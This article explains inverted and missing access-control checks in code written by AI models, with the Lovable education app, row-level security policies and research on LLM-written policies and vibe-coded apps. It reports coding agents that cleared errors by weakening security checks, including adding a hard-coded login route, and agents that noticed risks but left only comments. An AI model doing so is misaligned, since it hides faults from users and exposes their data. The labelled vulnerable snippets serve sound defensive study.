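# Detecting backwards access-control logic in code written by AI models

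## What it means for code to get access control backwards

Access control is the part of a program that decides whether a caller may perform a particular action on a particular object, such as whether a visitor may read an exam paper or delete an account. The code that makes one such decision is called a guard, and it is usually a condition just before the operation it protects. A backwards guard admits the people it should refuse and refuses the people it should admit, but the program still compiles and runs. Human programmers made this mistake long before AI models wrote code. It has become more pressing because people with no training in programming now publish software that a model wrote for them, often without anyone having read the guards.

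A case from February 2026 shows the fault in its plainest form. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, examined an education app on Lovable, a platform whose users describe an application in ordinary language and receive working code from an AI model. The app generated exams and graded students' submissions. Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in it, six of them critical, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. The worst was a guard in the app's database, which Serenities AI's *Lovable App Exposes 18,000 Users*, a post by a company that sells a competing app builder, reproduces:

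```
IF auth.role() = 'authenticated' THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Access denied';
END IF;
```

The call `auth.role()` returns `authenticated` for anyone who has signed in and `anon` for a visitor who has not. `RAISE EXCEPTION` aborts the function. A signed-in teacher therefore got an error, while the function ran for an anonymous visitor. Khan described the check as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". The same check appeared in several functions, so an anonymous visitor could read every user record, send bulk email through the platform, delete any account and grade students' tests.

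The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had drawn more than 100,000 views. Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support team, which closed the ticket without replying. A Lovable spokesperson told the press that every project comes with a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* described this as placing responsibility on users.

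None of these four accounts explains why the app seemed to work even though it returned errors to everyone who signed in. Part of the reason may be that the affected functions included account deletion and bulk email, which most teachers would rarely use. The app's pages may also have fetched their everyday data in some other way, but both explanations are guesses.

### The decisions a guard has to make

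Authentication establishes who a caller is, typically from a password or a session token. Authorization determines what that caller may do. In the education app, authentication worked, since the database correctly distinguished signed-in callers from anonymous ones. The authorization decision that followed was backwards, though press accounts describe the flaw as "inverted authentication logic".

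Authorization rules mostly depend on the caller's role and on which records the caller owns. A role, such as administrator or member, applies to a whole class of people. Ownership ties one caller to particular records, usually through a column that holds the owner's identifier. A rule that checks only roles can let members read messages, but it cannot limit each member to their own messages. That limit requires object-level authorization, which checks whether the caller may access a particular record, not only that type of record.

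Where the guards sit depends on how the developer built the application. In a conventional web application a server stands between the browser and the database, and the server's code holds the guards. Lovable's applications commonly have no such layer. As Palmer's technical notice *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes, the code in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database with a key that is public by design, and the application relies entirely on row-level security to keep the data private. Row-level security is a database feature that filters the rows a caller can read or change according to the caller's identity or role. A policy for it, close to one that Palmer recommends, looks like this:

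```
CREATE POLICY read_own ON records
  FOR SELECT TO authenticated
  USING (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The second line limits the policy to reading and to signed-in callers. The third line is the guard. The database evaluates it for each row and returns only the rows where it holds, so a caller who asks for the entire table gets only their own records. If the developer writes `USING (true)` instead, the condition holds for every row and the policy restricts nothing. Row-level security also applies to whole rows. If a table stores usernames and payment details together, anyone who may read a row can see both, so Palmer advises developers to put sensitive columns in a separate table.

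Access-control code must also handle requests that no rule mentions. Under deny-by-default, the program refuses them. The education app's guard instead blocked one class of caller and let everyone else through. Such a guard is fragile even when its condition is right, because any caller the programmer did not think of gets in. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, gives an example in *Authentication & Authorization Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. A script shows the ordinary page if the session's role equals "user" and the administrator's page otherwise. Users and administrators see the correct pages, but a visitor with no role also sees the administrator's page. The repaired version checks for both roles and refuses everyone else.

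*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports that some AI app builders made applications public by default, according to researchers at the security firm Red Access, and users had to change the setting manually. The firm counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Most of the assets may well have been public on purpose, and public access alone is not a fault.

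### Intended policy, implemented policy and inversion

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly when it is one. Let Q be the set of requests that a program can receive, where a request consists of a caller, an action and an object. The intended policy P assigns each request in Q the answer, permit or deny, that the people responsible for the system want, whether or not they wrote it down. The implemented policy I assigns each request the answer that the code gives when it runs. Two sets then hold everything that can go wrong:

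- Fail-open set = { q in Q : P(q) = deny and I(q) = permit }
- Fail-closed set = { q in Q : P(q) = permit and I(q) = deny }

The code is correct when both sets are empty. (Engineers also use "fail open" for a lock or firewall that lets everything through when it breaks down. Here the term covers any request that the code wrongly permits, breakdown or no breakdown.)

An inversion on a region R, where R is a non-empty subset of Q, means that I(q) is the opposite of P(q) for every q in R. This condition is too weak on its own, because any set of wrongly answered requests satisfies it, including requests that get through because a programmer forgot the guard. The fault is an inversion only if it is caused by a condition, a rule or a default that points the wrong way, and R is the set of requests whose answers that mistake reverses. If P permits some requests in R and denies others, the inversion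 lets unauthorized callers in and keeps authorized ones out, whereas an omitted guard can only let callers in.

On Khan's reading of the education app, Q divides into two classes of caller and the guard is wrong about both.

| Caller | Intended (P) | Implemented (I) | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | deny | permit | fail-open |
| Signed in | permit | deny | fail-closed |

The P column is an inference, since nobody has published the app owner's intended policy. The inference is safe for anonymous callers, but for signed-in callers its safety depends on the function. Hardly anyone running a school product would want every student to be able to delete any account, so the intended policy for account deletion was presumably narrower, perhaps "administrators only". In that case, the guard was correct to refuse ordinary students, though only by accident, and the region of inversion consists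 of anonymous callers and administrators.

Replacing `=` with `<>` in the first line would undo the reversal and lock strangers out, but the guard would still be too broad because any student who signed in could delete any account.

Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from establishing P. Anyone can observe I by sending requests and noting the responses, but P exists in people's heads, in scattered documents, or nowhere. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports a survey by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field of 34,545 Lovable projects that keep their data in Supabase, the database service that Lovable most often connects. On 24,664 of the sites, the first page view delivered database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. That figure describes I rather than the number of faults, because some entries, such as a shop's product list or a blog's articles, are meant for strangers.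 The 7,403 sites whose entries contained email addresses are closer to a count of faults, although some organisations publish addresses deliberately.

The parties to a dispute may disagree about P. In April 2026 a researcher showed that five requests from a free Lovable account could be enough to fetch a stranger's profile and public projects, along with the source code and database credentials. The Next Web reports that Lovable first responded publicly by calling the exposure "intentional behaviour". It then conceded that its documentation had not made clear what "public" implied, and partly apologised later the same day. Until the company settled what it had meant by a public project, nobody could say for certain which of those requests should have been refused.

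### A rule small enough to tabulate

Suppose we know that the intended policy, P, permits access exactly when the caller is an administrator (A) or owns the record (O). Signed-in callers fall into four cases, and P denies access only when neither A nor O holds. The other columns of the table show the answers under four different mistakes.

| Caller and record | Intended (P) | Whole rule reversed | Ownership test reversed | No check | Any signed-in caller |
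|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator, own record | permit | deny | permit | permit | permit |
| Administrator, another's record | permit | deny | permit | permit | permit |
| Member, own record | permit | deny | deny | permit | permit |
| Member, another's record | deny | permit | permit | permit | permit |

Reversing the whole rule inverts access on all four rows, and the first administrator to try to open a record would notice. Reversing only the ownership test, so that the code permits "administrator or not the owner", inverts access completely for members but leaves it correct for administrators. Each member can then read everybody's records except their own, while an administrator trying out the system sees nothing wrong.

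In the two right-hand columns, code with no check and code that admits every signed-in caller give the same answers in all four cases. Both are wrong only in the last row, where a member asks for someone else's record. A visitor with no account, whom the table leaves out, would distinguish the two, because only the code with no check lets that visitor in.

### Reversed, missing and too-broad checks

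The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness, has entries that roughly match these distinctions. An inversion belongs under CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization, because the program performs a check that gives wrong answers. Code with no check belongs under CWE-862, Missing Authorization. GÉANT illustrates missing authorization with a web route that returns the administrator's page to anyone who requests the address, without checking any condition first.

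The nearest Common Weakness Enumeration entry for the rule that admits any signed-in caller to any record is CWE-639, *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*. It covers a failure to stop one user from reaching another's data by changing the key that identifies it. The attacker is probably a legitimate, logged-in user who sees record 1041 in the address bar and requests 1042. Security practitioners also call this weakness an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization (BOLA). The Lovable flaw of April 2026 was of this type.

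An access-control flaw in a shared platform can affect many applications at once. CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) warns that on Adalo, a platform for building apps without code, authenticated users can retrieve the full user data of any application on the platform. The flaw affects more than a million applications, and their developers cannot prevent or fix it.

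Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* describes a related but subtler flaw, which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's own code. A request named an organisation and a project separately. The code looked up whether the organisation had consented to sharing data with an AI assistant, then gave the assistant tools that read from the project, without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. A member of two organisations could therefore name the one that allowed sharing and have the tools read a project belonging to the other. The consent condition was the right way round, but the code could apply it to the wrong organisation.

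The best-known vulnerability in Lovable's applications before 2026 differs from Khan's case, though people often confuse the two. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at the rival platform Replit, and a colleague found that they could retrieve a Lovable-built site's whole table of users by altering a request from the site. They then used a script to scan the homepages of 1,645 projects on a Lovable showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports 303 endpoints with inadequate row-level security across 170 of those projects, about one in ten. The script checked only homepages and didn't log in, so it could have missed other exposed data on the same sites.

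The finding entered the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. The United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), describes it as an insufficient row-level security policy that lets unauthenticated attackers read or write arbitrary tables of the generated sites. The database also marks the entry as disputed, because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The dispute was still on record in April 2026, when Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, last revised its entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes who has to make I match P, but does not deny that strangers could read the tables.

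In the projects Palmer examined, the policies were absent or too weak, so the faults were on the fail-open side and can be explained without a reversed condition. When Palmer returned to the original site in May 2025, row-level security appeared to work for signed-in requests, but a request with its authorization header removed was not restricted at all. Palmer could read the data and insert a record already marked as paid, bypassing the payment system. This resembles an inversion because strangers had more power than customers, as in the education app. But as far as Palmer's account shows, the customers had the access they were supposed to have, whereas Khan's guard turned entitled callers away.

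The difference between an absent policy and a reversed one also affects what an automated check can find. Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a row-level security policy existed, not whether the policy was correct. Such a scanner can catch a table with no policy, but it would pass `USING (true)` or a policy with its condition reversed.

The standard labels don't reliably capture these differences. The NVD entry files CVE-2025-48757 under CWE-863, although a table with no policy fits CWE-862 better. Palmer's formal disclosure to Lovable in April 2025 used three other CWE numbers. One covers incorrect permissions on a resource, and the other two, for exposure of system and personal information, describe the damage more than the mistake in the code. The CERT Coordination Center reports "missing authorization controls" at Adalo, where callers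 had to authenticate but one application's data was not properly separated from another's. PT Security's *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, blurs the differences most, because it groups a reversed guard with a missing policy. It lists the exposure of 18,697 records from the education app, "due to an inverted authentication check", as an incident under CVE-2025-48757.

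CWE-863 covers every kind of incorrect authorization check, so its entries include errors other than inversions. Vulnerability databases sorted by such labels therefore cannot show how common inversions are. To find that out, someone has to read the guard or compare its result for each caller with what the owner wanted.

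## How models come to write rules that point the wrong way

Sometimes the user states the access rule and the model mistranslates it into code. More often nobody states the rule, and the model guesses, leaves a placeholder or follows the existing code. A model can also write a correct check and later weaken it to get rid of an error message.

### Translating a prohibition

Some organisations keep their access rules outside the application, in a policy language that a separate program evaluates. One such language is Rego, which Open Policy Agent evaluates. Rego is hard to write, so teams have begun to describe rules in English and let a model produce the code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how well this works with a single prompt. They gave 372 English statements to Anthropic's model Claude and asked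 for Rego that denies access by default and keeps the original meaning.

Claude returned code for only 77 of them. Eight of the 77 were prohibitions, and for five of the eight the code contained no active rule denying anything. The authors report this as wrong deny semantics in 62.5% of deny policies, which is a large percentage resting on very few cases. For a sentence such as "nurses may not change prescriptions", the faulty output amounts to one line:

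```
default allow := false
```

This line makes `allow` false unless some other rule makes it true. On its own it gives the right answer, because a nurse who tries to change a prescription is refused along with everybody else. The trouble starts when the same policy also has to express "clinical staff may change prescriptions":

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.department == "clinical"
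  input.action == "change"
}
```

A nurse in the clinical department now gets in, since nothing in the code records that nurses are an exception. A default only covers requests that no rule permits, whereas a prohibition has to defeat a permission granted elsewhere. That takes a rule of its own:

```
deny if {
  input.subject.role == "nurse"
  input.action == "change"
}
```

Even this is not enough in Rego, where `deny` is an ordinary name with no built-in priority. Either the `allow` rule has to include `not deny`, or the application has to check both rules. Other policy systems build the priority in. In Next Generation Access Control, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a prohibition overrides any rule that grants the same operation (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*).

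The five failures are therefore missing rules, which don't necessarily produce wrong answers. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also ran negative tests, which check that the policy refuses a caller who lacks permission. Of the 77 policies, 74 passed, so at least two of the five without a deny rule must have passed.

Another translation of the same sentence gets the default backwards. If the model keeps the deny rule for nurses and adds `allow if not deny`, the policy admits everyone who is not a nurse, including visitors with no connection to the hospital. The guard in the Lovable education app had the same structure. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy built a system that forbids `allow if not deny` for prohibitions, requires an explicit deny rule, and splits each statement into its parts before the model writes any code. With this system, seven of the eight prohibitions had an active deny rule. They don't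 report how often the single prompt produced `allow if not deny`.

Exceptions cause similar trouble. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta said that models often capture an exception but fail to encode the restriction underneath it. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company that lets its finance managers issue payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but a request sent from the corporate network is exempt from that second condition. The obvious way to write this in Cedar, another policy language, is to give the exception its own rule:

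```
permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"IssuePayment", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"IssuePayment", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

A request succeeds if either rule permits it, so a manager on the corporate network can now issue payments at midnight. The exception was meant to waive only the approval requirement, but it also waives the time limit. The correct version has one rule, with the condition `businessHours && (approved || corporateNetwork)`.

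Zhou and colleagues measured how often current models get such requirements right. On 375 test scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. But GPT-6 Astra's policy met the whole requirement in only 33.6% of scenarios, and Claude Opus 5's in 30.7%. Each requirement came with checks that a solver could decide exactly. A "ceiling" check fails if the policy permits too much, and a "floor" check fails if it refuses too much. These correspond respectively to the fail-open and fail-closed sets defined earlier. A policy that fails any check counts as a failure, so the success rate treats a reversed condition and a slightly wrong threshold alike. Both models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks. An automated pipeline wrote the checks, and some of the failures may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous requirement.

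Models do much better on simpler material. Habib and colleagues had a model fill in a fixed template for each sentence of real policy documents, and a conventional program then built the policy from the templates. The rules were faithful to 95.7% of 714 sentences. But the run produced 1,036 permissions and only 50 prohibitions, so it is weak evidence about prohibitions.

### Vulnerabilities in 200 deployed applications

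AI models write most guards in ordinary application code, while building a feature the user asked for, rather than by translating a policy. The fullest evidence about these guards comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for traces left by Lovable and by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps), and found 74,800 repositories. They discarded the trivial and undocumented ones, then kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications running on the public internet, and they drew 200 of these 984 at random.

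Two coding agents each audited every application with two sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried harmless probes on the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the remaining candidates and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. These vulnerabilities were in 182 of the 200 applications. To check whether the agents had missed anything, two outside researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new.

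Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. Of these, 268 were rated high or critical, and 261 were in server-side code.

These figures provide little information about inversions. Deng and colleagues trace the category to missing or incomplete authorization checks and do not count reversed checks separately. They also kept only exploitable faults, and nobody can exploit a guard that refuses an entitled caller. Their data would therefore show the education app's guard as open to strangers but omit that it also turned teachers away.

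Two authors then examined the code, comments and commit history around each vulnerability to work out its cause. They sorted the causes into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent missed a requirement that the user had not stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design itself was only good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
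| Incomplete change propagation | The agent protected some parts of the code and not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent cleared an error by weakening a control | 100 | 8.4% |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a security step to a user who did not take it | 72 | 6.1% |
| Forgotten obligations | Temporary code stayed in the released application | 50 | 4.2% |
| Hallucination | The code relied on something that does not exist | 13 | 1.1% |
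| Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe request | 9 | 0.8% |

The shares cover all 1,186 vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues list broken access control as a main result of five modes (hidden rules, demo-oriented design, incomplete propagation, function fixes and forgotten obligations), but they do not break down the 339 by cause. The count for insecure instructions is probably too low, because the researchers could see only instructions left in the repository.

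### Clearing an error by weakening the check

When a guard wrongly refuses people, the user sees an error and complains. The quickest way to clear the error is to relax the guard. In one of the audited applications, an authentication error from Supabase was blocking logins, and the agent added a second login route with credentials written into the code. Deng and colleagues rated 77% of the vulnerabilities of this type as high or critical.

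An invented example shows how such a repair could produce an inversion. It uses the small rule from earlier, "permit if the caller is an administrator or owns the record":

```
if (!user.isAdmin && record.ownerId !== user.id) {
  return res.status(403).end();   // refuse
}
```

The logic is correct, but suppose the database stores the owner's ID as the number 17 while the login session stores it as the text "17". JavaScript's `!==` treats the two as different, so members get an error even on their own records. A user reports this, and the agent changes `!==` to `===`. The error disappears because a number and a text string are never equal under `===`, so the guard no longer refuses anyone and every signed-in caller can read every record.

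Months later somebody tidies up the ID types. The comparison starts to work, and the code now contains the reversed ownership test tabulated earlier.

Deng and colleagues do not report how many of their 100 cases involved a flipped condition and how many involved a check that the agent removed or bypassed. The bypassed login belongs to the second group.

### Placeholder code that ships

Agents often write a temporary version of a check and mark it for later. One audited application had a login route much like this one:

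```
app.post('/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findByEmail(req.body.email);
  // TODO: check password once the column exists
  req.login(user, () => res.json(user));
});
```

The database had no password column yet, so the agent postponed the password check, and the application went live without it. Anyone who knows a user's email address can sign in as that user. Even if every access check after login correctly enforces what the account's owner may do, an impostor gets the same permissions. This type of fault was fairly rare, but the authors rated 90% of the cases as high or critical.

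Demo-oriented design, in which the agent did not plan to revise the code later, was more than three times as common. One application stored secret access tokens in the visitor's browser in Base64, which anyone can decode, and a comment explained that this was for a demo. Placeholders also occur in authorization, where an `isAdmin` function that always returns `true` makes the small rule permit everyone.

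### A rule nobody stated

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from requirements that the user never mentioned. Suppose someone asks for a page where customers can view an invoice, and the model writes this:

```
app.get('/invoices/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await invoices.find(req.params.id));
});
```

The page works for every customer who follows the link to their own invoice, but it has no object-level check, so any customer can read any invoice. The user never stated an ownership rule and may not have thought of one.

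An abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel suggests why coding agents do worse at authorization than at other kinds of security. The speakers' agents produced no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two classic web vulnerabilities for which database libraries and web frameworks supply standard protections. Authorization has no such generic solution, because a library can't determine who should see an invoice. The agents handled basic authorization reasonably well but struggled with anything beyond that.

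Even a model that thinks of the ownership rule may apply it to the wrong callers. The security firm Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications from identical prompts, a test also covered in SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the beginning of a check that Claude wrote for deleting products from an online shop. In outline it does this:

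```
if ($user) {
    // administrators: any product; sellers: only their own
}
```

The code checks ownership only if the caller is signed in. A signed-in seller can delete only their own products, but a visitor with no account skips the check and can delete anyone's unless later code stops them. Of the documented examples, this is the closest to the education app's guard, although here signed-in callers get the right answers.

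Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested vague requests directly in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*. They ran a benchmark of 2,700 prompts in nine programming languages on eight models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the request left security requirements unstated, as in "implement a login API", 66% of the outputs were vulnerable. When the request openly conflicted with good practice, for instance by asking for credentials to be stored locally, 52% were. The researchers suggest that a visible conflict may make models more cautious. Experts labelled the code with the help of static analysis tools. The figures cover every kind of vulnerability, so they support the general point about unstated rules more than any claim about access control.

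For *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications, each either a URL shortener or a message board. Its scanner found 196 faults, of which only 22 concerned authorization, fewer than Xint had expected. In straightforward cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post, the models consistently added the ownership check. But in a large content-management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure, authorization was the largest category, with 66 of 238 faults. For example, a user who managed one board could edit another. The researchers hypothesize that an ownership check is easy to write in one place, but a large application needs it in hundreds, and models miss a few.

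This is a vendor's study with only one large application and no human-written code for comparison. It also describes the faults as proven exploitable in one place, but says elsewhere that they were checked against the source and not exploited. Its percentages depend heavily on what else the scanner counts, since 71 of the 196 faults in small applications were things like missing rate limits. The small applications had about 0.8 authorization faults each, against 1.7 access-control faults each in Deng and colleagues' sample. Size may explain part of the gap, because 185 of the 200 applications in that sample had more than 5,000 lines of code.

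### Copying a flawed pattern

When an agent adds to an existing application, it reads the surrounding code and tends to match it. If the repository already contains the invoice route above, a request for receipts may well produce its twin:

```
app.get('/receipts/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await receipts.find(req.params.id));
});
```

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured this effect in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). In 96 tasks, they asked agents to add a new service to a repository of small web services. The existing services were either secure or deliberately flawed, and the agent did not need them for its task. Compared with an empty repository, flawed services reduced the share of results that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Telling agents to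 follow the existing structure and style increased the harm, and for GLM 5.3 it doubled the loss from 4.5 to 9 points.

The effect on access control is less clear. Fourteen of the 24 kinds of service included tests for CWE-863, which Sun and colleagues use to mean missing authorization, but the largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. The study's most striking result, a gap of 35.4 points between secure and insecure surrounding code, comes from a separate experiment on memory errors in C and C++, where the agents had to read that code to finish the job. It is good evidence that agents copy flaws, but not that they copy reversed guards. Like Deng, Gupta, Ma, Zhou and the Xint researchers, Sun and colleagues report no separate count of inversions.

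Agents also fail to copy good patterns. In one application from Deng and colleagues' sample, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older routes open. The 110 cases of incomplete change propagation include both this kind of omission and new code that bypasses a protection the rest of the application already has.

### What better prompts and set-ups changed

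To find out which conditions make these faults more or less likely, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities in their study and restored each application to its state just before the fault appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the same or a similar fault came back. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model. Every other set-up changed one thing from that baseline. Each row of the table covers 210 runs.

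| Set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has added security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

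Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which faults came back, even though the prompt did not name the fault. For unstated rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. Repairs that weaken a check came back most often in the baseline runs, at 48.1%. They still came back in 25.9% of runs with either the production prompt or the hardening instructions. The detailed technical prompt did worst, apparently because the agents followed it literally and used less judgement. Some results for individual failure modes come from a dozen runs, and the experiment tracked only the original fault, so a set-up that prevented it could still have introduced another.

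Security reminders helped in the other experiments too. Ma and colleagues found that reminders lowered the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. Reminders were much less reliable when the request itself conflicted with security, and 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the reminder. Sun and colleagues found that flawed neighbouring code did less harm when the model was warned not to bring in bugs from existing code than when it was told to follow that code's style, but secure neighbouring code also helped less.

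A lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review memory-unsafe code the agents had just written, they identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases. Without that request, the best of the five models warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and three never did. In Deng and colleagues' replays, the fault came back in 434 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had acknowledged the risk while working. It often added a warning or comment to the code instead of fixing the problem.

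## Why running the code does not reveal the fault

After writing a guard, a coding agent usually runs the program, and often a set of tests, before it reports that the work is finished. The guard returns permit or deny, but that result alone doesn't show whether the decision is correct. Checking it requires another source, such as a written rule, an earlier version of the program or a person who knows who should have access. Software testers call this source a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Most programs have no complete oracle, which testers call the test oracle problem.

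### Where a verdict can come from

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, challenged the common assumption that a tester can always tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if a tester would need an extraordinary amount of time to work out the correct output. An example is a program that searches for a number nobody knows. A guard has no oracle until somebody decides who should get in. Once that policy is settled, anyone who knows it can pick the correct output at once, because there are only two possibilities.

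*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a partial function that accepts or rejects runs of a program. It is partial because it may give no verdict on some runs. The survey also defines the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. For access control, the ground truth follows directly from the intended policy P. The program's answer I(q) to a request q is correct exactly when I(q) = P(q).

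Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they covered. The table shows how each kind applies to the rule "permit if the caller is an administrator or owns the record".

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Applied to the small rule | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | Compare each answer with "A or O" | 317 |
| Derived | Another artefact, such as documentation or an earlier version | Compare each answer with last month's release | 245 |
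| Implicit | General knowledge that events such as crashes are faults | Check that the request causes no error | 76 |
| Human | A person's judgement, for want of an automated oracle | Ask the system's owner about each answer | 56 |

With a specified oracle, a tester can check every answer, but practitioners seldom write specifications, as Barr and colleagues point out. A derived oracle comes from another source, such as an earlier release, a mined specification or other runs of the same program, and is only as reliable as that source. If the earlier release had the same reversed check, both releases give the same results and the fault stays hidden. Human judgement is slow, so much of the research on it aims to reduce the number of results people have to check or to make those results clearer.

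Implicit oracles are easy to use because they require no knowledge of what a program is for. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs and watches for crashes, depends on them. But a program that wrongly permits access does not crash. It finds the record and returns it exactly as it would for the owner.

An implicit oracle can even pass a faulty guard and fail a correct one, because programs often refuse a request by raising an error. The guard in the Lovable education app did so. Suppose a tester sends that app an anonymous request and checks only that no error occurs. The reversed guard passes because it runs the function, while a corrected guard fails because it raises an error. The check would catch the reversed guard only if the tester signed in first.

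### The detection condition

A test of a guard consists of a request q and an expected answer e, and it passes if I(q) = e. A test suite T is a set of such pairs. It reveals a fault under the following condition:

- T contains a pair (q, e) such that I(q) ≠ P(q) and e = P(q).

A test can reveal the fault only if it sends a request on which the implemented policy differs from the intended one, and takes its expected answer from the intended policy. Because a guard has only two possible answers, every test falls into one of four cells. The cell names come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

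| | Expected answer is right, e = P(q) | Expected answer is wrong, e ≠ P(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard is right, I(q) = P(q) | Weak: the test passes | Invalid: the test fails, a false alarm |
| Guard is wrong, I(q) ≠ P(q) | Fault-revealing: the test fails | Fault-enforcing: the test passes |

A test that enforces the fault is worse than no test, because it passes while the guard is wrong and fails once somebody fixes it, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

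The condition sets no requirement for how many tests there are or how much of the code they run, which developers often measure as line coverage, the share of lines executed. The small rule fits on one line, so a single request gives it full line coverage but tests only one of its four cases.

If a guard is wrong about every request, any request satisfies the first half of the condition. Every positive test that reaches the guard must fail, because the guard refuses an entitled caller. With the whole small rule reversed, all three positive tests fail: an administrator opening their own record, an administrator opening somebody else's, and a member opening their own. In the education app, one test in which a signed-in teacher called an affected function that teachers were entitled to use would have exposed the fault. Complete inversions are therefore the easiest kind to catch, provided somebody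 runs such a test.

### Inversions that survive testing

Some tests never reach the guard. Developers often replace part of a program with a stand-in, called a mock, so that a test runs quickly and needs no real login:

```
auth.canOpen = () => true;   // stand-in for the guard

test('member opens own record', async () => {
  const res = await get('/records/17', member);
  expect(res.status).toBe(200);   // success
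});
```

This looks like a positive test of the small rule, but it passes whatever the real `canOpen` contains. A database test can hide a fault in the same way, even without a mock. PostgreSQL, the database Supabase uses, does not apply row-level security to superusers or, by default, to the owner of a table. A developer who tests a query from such an account sees all the rows, even if the policy would refuse every customer.

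Other tests reach the guard with an account too powerful to show the fault. Developers usually try out their applications as administrators. For an administrator, A is true, so "A or anything" is also true, and the second half of the rule cannot affect the result. Of the four mistakes tabulated earlier, testing as an administrator reveals only a reversal of the whole rule.

A suite may also try every kind of entitled caller and still miss a guard whose only fault is allowing requests it should deny, because that guard passes every positive test. Claude wrote such a check for deleting a shop's products, which examined ownership only when the caller had signed in. Administrators and sellers would pass every test of what they may do, and only a test from a visitor with no account would show the problem. The requests that should be denied are also the great majority. If 1,000 members have one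 record each and may access only their own, the code should permit 1,000 of their possible requests and deny 999,000. One negative test may cover all these denials if the code treats members alike, but somebody has to think of the rule before writing the test.

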